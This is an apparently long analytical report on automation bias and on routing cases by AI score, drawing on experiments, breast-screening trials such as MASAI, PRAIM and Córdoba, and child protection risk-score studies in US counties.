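Reviewers also differ in how readily they accept a machine's suggestion. In the emissions experiment, 1,230 participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall, partly because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the sceptics might well have been less accurate. Participants who had skipped the survey performed like the more favourable half, so an organisation that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes might mostly get trusting ones.

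Goulas and colleagues found something similar among teachers. The AI label clearly changed how teachers under 51 and those confident with technology handled the harsh mark, but had little or no effect on how the others did. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so this is only suggestive, but it casts doubt on the idea that staff who are comfortable with AI oversee it best.

Expertise tends to reduce reliance on both good and bad advice. In experiments on estimates and forecasts, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters followed algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Relying less on advice helps when the advice is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors made mistakes on 66% of the questions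 where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for online participants. People would have made some of these mistakes without AI, but those who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer.

Studies of specialists working in their own field find less automation bias than the classic laboratory experiments would suggest. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four didn't. The four that didn't all used specialists on realistic tasks, while many of the others paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), clear automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. It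 did seem to make the resulting errors larger.

This is somewhat encouraging for routing. The machine's suggestions are worst on cases in the uncertainty band, so experts' reluctance to follow them should do more good there than elsewhere. But the 7% rate comes from an experiment in which people knew researchers were watching, and approval rates in working systems may differ.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

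One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people reached legal verdicts from testimony, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the assessment was wrong, people who judged first came closer to what the testimony indicated. When it was right, seeing it first appeared to help in one experiment, but the benefit wasn't significant in the second, which had more participants and a more sensitive scale.

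The experiment compared verdicts from people who hadn't yet seen the AI's answer with verdicts from people who had. The first group might have changed their verdicts after seeing it. To be sure of the benefit, an organisation would have to record the reviewer's first judgement and act on it, for instance by sending the case to a second person whenever that judgement differs from the machine's.

A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had a similar result. Interventions of this kind, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, either withhold information for a while or make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, reviews the evidence and concludes that in one-off decisions they reduce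 automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a 373-participant experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such interventions failed. They did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's score could also make under-reliance worse. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues already gave their own evidence too much weight, and committing to an answer first might have made them less willing to change their minds.

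Making a reviewer decide from scratch also uses up most of the time a suggestion is supposed to save. This matters less with routing than in a system where people check everything, because few cases are routed.

### Explanations, prompts and warnings

A machine's explanations don't always help people notice when it is wrong, though designers often hope they will. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. In other work, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. The tutors in *AI Knows Best?* did better than online participants when shown only the AI's label, but there was no significant difference when the label came with written reasoning.

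The condition about effort fits the emissions experiment. An explanation that pointed to the right cell of the table would make garbled numbers trivial to catch, but participants caught most of those anyway. It would barely help them decide whether the figure met the definition, which is where they failed. Many borderline cases in welfare or child protection raise this second kind of problem, since the facts may be clear enough while people disagree about their significance.

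Some researchers instead try to get people to question the machine's reasoning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on 214 people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Participants thought a different prompt, based on "what if" questions, was more helpful. An organisation that picks its review screen by staff preference could therefore choose the less effective one.

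Plain warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of people warned that the AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often it was wrong. According to the paper's full title, warnings reduced how much people picked up the AI's bias. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment received a specific warning about discrimination, but the generic AI still shifted their choices towards men. That experiment had no unwarned group, so the shift might have been larger without the warning.

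Making people answer for their decisions may work better than paying them for accuracy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, whereas the bonus in the emissions experiment had no effect.

Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody would have a reason to accept a wrong answer just to avoid the extra work. They didn't test this, but they found that having to type a correction also discouraged people from rejecting right answers. Reviewers freed from that work would therefore probably catch more errors but also reject more right answers, and the second group would have to sort out both.

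## Clinical trials of routing mammograms by score

The largest trials of using a model's score to decide how much human review each case gets have been in breast screening. The reviewers were radiologists reading patients' mammograms as part of their normal work, and biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer.

### Double reading and interval cancers

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, for example, they read it independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. But *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) points out that this doubles the work, when the vast majority of examinations are negative. In the trials described here, screening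 detected cancer in only five to seven women per 1,000. Giving every examination the same attention therefore seems wasteful.

Detection rates alone are a poor measure of a screening method, because a method can raise them by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have done harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect but doctors diagnose before the next round or, after a woman's last scheduled screening, within two years.

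In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see no sign of cancer in 69% of them, even in retrospect. Better reading can therefore prevent only a minority of interval cancers, and a trial needs very many women to detect the reduction.

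### MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, which worked as follows:

1. A commercial program, Transpara, scored the examination from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two.
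3. The radiologist could see the score while reading the images. If it was 8 or higher, the radiologist then turned on marks that showed the suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting.

Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so the same people worked in both groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers after a two-year follow-up.

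| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

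Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support would raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more, and they ruled that out. They couldn't show that it lowered the rate, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. England launched a much larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, which might be enough to settle whether AI support lowers the rate.

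The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers detected were probably dangerous ones caught early, and others may never have caused symptoms. The follow-up so far can't show how many were of each kind.

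### What MASAI's rule tested

MASAI gave the extra reading to the examinations with the highest scores, and an examination scored 5 got the same single reading as one scored 1. The trial therefore did not test sending uncertain cases with mid-range scores to people. The model did not decide any examination on its own.

The borderline cases may nevertheless be the ones with the highest scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening records, reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87% of screen-detected cancers. If the same was true in Sweden, about 8% of the 3,800 women who scored 10 had a screen-detected cancer. Under standard reading, about a quarter of recalled women had cancer. A score of 10 is therefore far from enough reason to recall a woman, and a second opinion is probably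 more useful at that score than at scores in the middle of the scale.

In the Norwegian records, 55% of interval cancers were in women whose mammograms had scored 9 or lower. MASAI's rule would have given those women only one reader. The trial can't show whether a second reader would have helped them, because it didn't compare cut-offs.

The trial's results also do not separate the effect of routing from that of assistance. Removing most of the second readings should, if anything, have reduced the number of cancers detected, so the increase must have come from something else, most likely the scores and marks that the radiologists saw. To measure the effect of routing alone, the researchers would have needed another group in which the score determined the number of readers but the readers saw none of the AI's output.

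Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score to create a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on examinations scored as low-risk and miss fewer cancers on those scored as high-risk. The same influence produces automation bias when the machine is wrong.

A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, separated the two effects more clearly. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, a panel of senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the AI's marks visible. Researchers can therefore attribute any additional cancers found to the extra review, although the panel still had the AI's marks to help it.

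The Swedish radiologists often dismissed the AI's findings. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit these dismissals with keeping false alarms low. The radiologists may also have become better at using the AI. Detection was about 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the system and came to trust it as they learned what happened to the women they recalled, though the increase could also be chance.

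### PRAIM and the untagged middle

A German study called PRAIM came closer to using an uncertainty band. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. The software, made by the company Vara, divided the examinations into three groups:

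- It tagged the least suspicious 57% as normal in the radiologist's worklist.
- It marked the most suspicious 1.5% for a warning. The warning appeared only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious, and it showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.
- It gave no opinion on the remaining 42%.

Radiologists still read everything, including the examinations tagged normal, so this was a band for advice and not for decisions.

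Radiologists could choose, for each examination, whether to use Vara's viewer or their ordinary one, so women weren't randomly assigned to groups. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer.

This caused a serious selection problem, because radiologists could see the normal tag before choosing a viewer. Some read all the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did so because Vara's viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because annotations made in one viewer didn't display properly in the other during consensus conferences. As a result, the comparison group had a higher proportion of suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that even a small difference in how often radiologists used the viewer for the two kinds of examination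 (66.8% against 61.7%) could produce a false difference of 13.6% in detection rates.

They learned of this from radiologists during the study and abandoned their original analysis plan. The new analysis in effect compared examinations that had the same readers and the same tag (normal or not), with most weight on readers who often used both viewers. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
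|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection was higher with AI both before and after adjustment, and the adjusted increase of 17.6% is statistically significant. The finding on recalls is much less robust, since recalls were 16% higher with AI before adjustment and 2.5% lower after it, and that decrease could be due to chance.

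The adjustment can't account for how suspicious an examination looked within the untagged group. If radiologists switched viewers for the most suspicious ones, the true benefit would be larger than the estimate. The researchers also ran the analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and got 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the margin of error was about ten points either way. Vara funded the study and helped design it and write it up.

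### Warnings, tags and reading time

PRAIM's records of individual warnings reveal more about reviewers than its overall comparison does. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for a warning. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings after judging an examination unsuspicious, and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, or 48%. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women.

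The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted increase of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed them, although the second radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway. The design resembles the experiments in which people judged a case before seeing the machine's answer, except that here radiologists saw the answer only when they disagreed with it.

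Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings (52%). It will take two to three years of follow-up to find out whether any of those women had cancers that became apparent later. Until then, nobody can say whether the radiologists showed good judgement or trusted the machine too little.

The normal tag could have done harm by making radiologists careless. They took a median of 16 seconds over an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds over an untagged one and 99 seconds over one marked for a warning. But examinations tagged normal are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the comparison group. (MASAI's 44% reduction is in readings, not hours. If low-scoring examinations are also quicker to read in Sweden, the saving in time was smaller.)

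The cancers found in examinations tagged normal are a better indication of automation bias. Radiologists found 20 among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group (0.23 per 1,000). Automation bias would produce a difference in this direction, but the numbers are tiny and unadjusted, so the difference might be due to chance. Even if the tag did cause it, radiologists in the AI group missed about 16 cancers as a result, far fewer than the warnings helped them find. The tag also doesn't seem to have stopped radiologists from disagreeing with it, since they sent about 5% of the examinations tagged normal to a consensus conference in both groups.

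Readers found only 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal in the AI group. Reading each of these examinations once, at an average of 39 seconds, would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. The readers also recalled 1,905 women for tests, about 95 for every cancer found. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read these examinations, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls were 15% lower.

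### The Córdoba trial

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested this kind of automation and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial in detail. It covered 31,301 women in Córdoba, and every examination went through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, Transpara classified it as normal if it scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read it with AI support if it scored 8 to 10.

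| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose by 15%. Recalls also rose by 15%, well beyond the 5% that the researchers had set as acceptable. That is about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers detected. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays. The workload for tomosynthesis fell by almost two-thirds.

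Because the trial put the same women through both procedures, it shows which known cancers each one missed. The AI strategy found 54 that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. Only 11 of those 24 were in examinations that the AI had rated low-risk and no radiologist had read. Two radiologists with AI support had read the other 13 and didn't detect the cancer. Finding the 11 cancers took nearly 40,000 readings under the standard procedure, or about 3,600 per cancer, while the AI strategy needed about 100 readings for each cancer it found.

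Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, so a lower cut-off might suit programmes that use tomosynthesis. The unread examinations could also contain more cancers that neither procedure detected. The trial can't compare interval cancer rates, because every woman went through both procedures.

The model made final decisions only in the Córdoba trial, and only for mammograms with low scores. It could not recall a woman by itself in any of the three trials. Chow's rule also gives no automatic positive decisions when even the highest scores carry a fairly low risk, as in Douglas County.

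### From screening to casework

These results are good evidence that a model can take over some easy cases, or reduce the human attention they get, without an obvious loss. They are much weaker evidence that this would work in welfare or child protection, because mammography is unusually well suited to routing by score.

In most cases, screening programmes eventually learn whether a woman had cancer. MASAI's researchers could link each woman to a cancer registry, and a cancer that screening missed will often show up later. Radiologists also get feedback from the tests on the women they recall. By contrast, a child protection office that closes a report without investigating may never learn whether the child was being harmed. Allegheny County's model predicts removal from home, which also depends on whether the county investigates.

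The radiologists were also looking for something well defined: cancer, which a biopsy can confirm or rule out. There is no such test for whether a dirty coat and a missed breakfast amount to neglect. The people checking emissions figures did worst when they had to apply a definition.

Low-scoring cases are also safer in mammography screening than in child welfare. In Córdoba, about one in 1,800 of the examinations that nobody read contained a cancer that standard reading found. In Allegheny, about one in 100 of the lowest-risk referrals that the county investigated led to foster care within two years. The two outcomes aren't equivalent, but an office that closed such referrals unread would miss cases at a far higher rate.

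Eleven of MASAI's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. They could also refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, which is much more support than a call screener with a queue and one supervisor has.

Routing might help more in casework than in screening if an office sends uncertain cases to people who have time to gather new facts. A second radiologist looks at the same images as the model, whereas a caseworker can telephone the school or visit the family. A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, suggests how valuable new information can be. It used an AI score to pick out women at high risk despite a clear mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who then had an MRI scan.

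Finally, a radiologist has few ways to change a score, because the software calculates it directly from the images. Caseworkers, by contrast, often enter some of the facts themselves, and an office's records can vary with local habits. Even with standardised images, a threshold set at one site doesn't always work at another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate Google's mammography system when they tried it at 12 British sites. Although PRAIM's radiologists couldn't alter the scores, they still disrupted the study by choosing which examinations to read with the AI, mainly because their old software was more convenient.

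## Field trials and natural experiments in child protection offices

Several American counties have tested risk scores on real reports of child maltreatment, a field where caseworkers have no definitive test to show whether their decisions were right. When someone calls a hotline, staff have a few minutes to screen the report in or out, based on the allegation and the family's history. If they screen it in, an investigator visits the home and can offer services or, in severe cases, seek to remove a child. If they screen it out, the family may never learn about the report.

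People still made every decision, so the studies bear on routing mainly by showing at which scores the model's output changed what people did.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, discussed each referral for about 20 minutes on average and had to agree on a decision. They investigated about 30% of referrals.

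Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to two groups. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in one group, while the same screen showed no score for children in the other. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

The score predicted removal from home within two years. The predicted chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

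An agency's records mostly show the harm it looked for, so Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure what happened to the children. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
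| Injuries | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

An earlier draft reported a 29% fall in injuries. All six measures fell, but none of the falls is significant at the usual 5% level. When the researchers combined the measures into one index of harm, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That fall is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't.

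The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, and some of the other methods they tried give p-values of up to 0.10. The most dramatic result, a 60% fall in the number of children with extreme levels of harm, involves only about 20 children, and they hadn't planned that analysis either. The trial is good evidence that the score had some benefit, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

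For 11% of the children in the group with the score, teams tried to look it up but the system couldn't show it. These children fared about as well as those in the other group, which is a reassuring check.

### Why high scores didn't lead to more investigations

Teams investigated about the same share of children whether or not they were given the score, and in both groups the share hardly varied with the score. More investigations of high-scoring families therefore don't explain the finding. An earlier draft reported that the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring families, but that result disappeared when Grimon and Mills left out 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group that never looked at the tool.

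An agency can have good reasons not to investigate more families with high scores. State law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. In the previous year, the agency had also investigated 30% of the children with the top score, so another visit to them may add little.

Teams seem to have chosen different children when they could see the score. Children whom they screened out with the score later had less hospital harm than those they screened out without it. The agency investigated neither group, so this difference suggests that teams got better at recognising the safer families, although it is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators, who didn't see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams had screened in with it and 6% of those screened in without it.

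Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on information the model didn't have. The meeting notes give this some support. Teams that saw the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". These changes are small and don't show that the extra attention led to better decisions. The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

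The score helped mainly in cases that the teams themselves found difficult. About half the children were on referrals whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". The score reduced harm by about 0.10 standard deviations among these children and had no measurable effect on the others. The benefit was also concentrated in referrals that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. These patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for the score, so the difficult cases weren't simply those with middling scores. A rule that routed only cases with middling scores to reviewers would miss many of the difficult ones.

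### Whether the model should have decided more

Grimon and Mills also used the trial to estimate what would have happened if the model had made more of the decisions. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A rule requiring an investigation at 20 would therefore have caught a lot of harm in an office without the tool, but would have added much less once teams could see the score. This estimate is imprecise (p = 0.07).

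They then considered a rule of investigating only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Teams had investigated some children whom this rule would have excluded. The researchers couldn't observe how those children would have fared without an investigation, so they assumed, in the rule's favour, that the children would have been no worse off. Even so, with realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, average harm was slightly higher under the rule than when teams decided with access to the score, though the difference could be due to chance. The rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated.

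This supports keeping people involved, but it doesn't test routing, because the rule replaced people at every score and routing would replace them only at the highest and lowest scores.

### Northampton and Douglas counties

Baron and colleagues ran a 14-month randomised evaluation in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see the risk score, the children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more of them entered foster care. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

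The fall in later referrals is a better sign that decisions improved than the increase in foster care, which isn't a benefit in itself. But the fall is hard to interpret, because a child who has moved out of a home is less likely to be the subject of a new report about that home. Referrals are also a noisy measure of harm. In the Colorado trial, new referrals from the police fell by 12.5% with the score, while those from schools and other education professionals rose by 7.6%, and either change could be due to chance.

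Douglas County, also in Colorado, began a year-long randomised trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated it. In Grimon and Mills's summary, discussion time fell slightly and investigation rates changed somewhat. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

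The randomisation method also made effects harder to find. The Douglas County researchers randomised the score by team and day instead of by household, so if someone reported a family twice, one team might discuss it without the score and another with it. As the trial went on, there were fewer families that teams had never discussed with a score. The transcripts of the county's meetings are more informative about how teams treated particular scores.

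### Morning and afternoon teams

In another large western county, a software limitation created a natural experiment because teams could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to study the tool that produces the score, which the county introduced in December 2021. Vaithianathan has helped develop several such tools. Each team had an hour to discuss up to four referrals, and the screen showed the score with one of five risk categories, coloured from green to red.

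Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score reduced investigations of low-risk families, left decisions about higher-risk families unchanged and had less effect over time. Their detailed results are more mixed. They analysed the tool both by whether a team used the score and by whether the score was available to it. The table shows the change in the share of referrals that teams screened in, from the most adjusted version of each analysis.

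| Risk category | Team used the score | Score was available |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 points | −3.7 points |
| Low | −9.1 points | −4.0 points |
| Medium | −8.6 points | −2.2 points |
| High | −4.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Very high | −1.7 points | +1.6 points |

Where teams used the score, investigations fell about as much at medium risk as at low risk and hardly changed at very low risk, so the effect was not at the ends of the scale. Where the score was available, whether or not teams used it, investigations fell at low and very low risk and seem to have risen for high-risk families. Comparing cases by availability is fairer because teams chose when to use the score and may have chosen unusual cases.

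But even that comparison is weak. The study has about 130,000 observations, each of one child on one referral, but the analysis of availability uses about 22,800 of them and the analysis of use only 6,845. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Mornings and afternoons evidently differed in other ways. The researchers can't check whether morning teams already screened in more before the tool arrived, because the timestamps from that period are too unreliable to separate mornings from afternoons.

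Haim and Vaithianathan also report that low-risk families more often got an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. But in their most fully adjusted analysis of use, these families got fewer informal assessments when teams used the score.

A separate test compared families just above and below each boundary between risk categories. Their predicted risks are nearly the same, so a jump in investigations at a boundary probably comes from the label and its colour. Most boundaries showed little sign of a jump, but where orange changed to red, at the top of the scale, teams screened in more families and sent more of them for formal investigation. Where very low risk changed to low risk, investigations unexpectedly fell. People may therefore respond to where an organisation sets category boundaries as well as to the risk itself.

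The effect faded even though use of the tool increased over time, which is puzzling. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams had learned what they could from the score or had learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate.

They found that the score predicted later removals better than the teams' decisions did, and suggested that a simple rule based on it might outperform the teams. This seems to conflict with the Colorado trial, but the two studies measured success differently. A model trained to predict removal has a built-in advantage when it is judged on how well it predicts removal. Teams also consider whether an investigation would help, and a high-risk child whom the agency visited last month may be a poor choice for another visit.

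### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared neglect referrals in Allegheny County before and after the tool arrived in 2016. Their data cover 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, about half of them involving a Black child. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, it shrank by 3.1 points, from 6.4.

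The county had changed what the tool measured, so the researchers recalculated scores for earlier and later referrals using one version of the model to make them comparable. This also excluded from the analysis some wrong scores that screeners had seen because of a technical error. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's Department of Human Services, explains that the first version predicted new referrals as well as removals. The county stopped predicting new referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

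The racial gap shrank most at scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or 65%. The county's procedure usually makes an investigation the default in this range. Investigations of high-scoring families increased, and the increase was larger for White families, which narrowed the gap. The gap in removals within three months also shrank by about half.

Smaller disparities could mean that screeners treated everyone equally badly, so the researchers also looked at two kinds of error. They counted a referral as missed if screeners closed it and a child went into foster care within six months. They counted an investigation as needless if no child went into foster care in that time, though such an investigation can still help a family.

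| Share of neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Needless investigation | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |

Both errors became less common overall for both groups. Missed cases fell only among the highest scores, where needless investigations rose. Needless investigations fell at scores of 1 to 12 and 13 to 17, so the middle of the scale changed too, even though screeners usually saw only a number there, with no recommendation.

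A comparison over time can mistake other changes for the effect of a tool. Pennsylvania, for example, had widened its definition of child abuse shortly before the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues had a partial check, because the county must investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse, whatever its score. Needless investigations of those reports became more common over the same period, so a general trend probably doesn't explain why needless investigations of neglect fell. Abuse reports can't provide a similar check on missed cases, because the county never screens them out.

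The overall racial gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then partly returned, but the reduction at the highest scores lasted. This is consistent with the fading that Haim and Vaithianathan describe. People can lose interest in a score, but a default stays in effect unless someone acts to overturn it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make investigation the default at high scores and require teams to give reasons for an override.

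The Colorado trial found its main racial effect among children with below-median scores. When teams did not see the score, they were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child in this group than another child with a similarly low score. The gap almost disappeared when teams saw the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups behind this comparison, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

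### Why effects might cluster at the ends of the scale

The four studies with results by score don't all show the same pattern:

| Study | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Same investigation rate | Same investigation rate | Same rate, but less harm among children left uninvestigated |
| Baron and colleagues | Little change | Little change | More services and foster care |
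| Haim and Vaithianathan | Fewer investigations | Fewer where teams used the score, little change where it was available | Unclear |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Fewer needless investigations | Fewer needless investigations | More investigations and fewer missed cases |

The evidence for effects at the two ends of the score range is strongest for high scores, where two studies found more intervention and a third found better decisions. It is weaker for low scores, and two of the studies also found changes in the middle of the range.

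Extreme scores may have larger effects partly because they are more surprising. A worker learns something important from seeing that a child has a 48% chance of removal, while a middling score mostly confirms that the family is much like the others in the queue. Rules also tend to apply to extreme scores, as in Allegheny. But the pattern could be partly statistical, because a study that divides a few thousand children by score can easily miss a modest change in one group.

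In the Colorado trial, investigation rates stayed the same at every level of risk, but the teams chose different children to investigate. "Little change" in the middle of the risk range could therefore mean that the score had no influence there, or that it led people to investigate some families instead of others.

### What this means for routing

None of these researchers randomised a routing rule. In every county, people still read even the reports with very low scores. The studies therefore can't show what would happen if a model closed those reports by itself, or whether staff would use the time saved to make better decisions about the rest.

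The improvements at high scores are a reason for caution about automating those decisions, because they came from people who had the score and could also consider the allegation. If the model decided these cases alone, the agency might lose some of the benefit. Allegheny's arrangement, in which the score sets a default that a supervisor can overturn, has better support than full automation.

In the middle of the score range, a weak response to the score is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people relied on their own assessment instead of copying the model's. It doesn't show that their assessment was good. They might have had better information than the model, or these cases might have been as hard for them as for the model.

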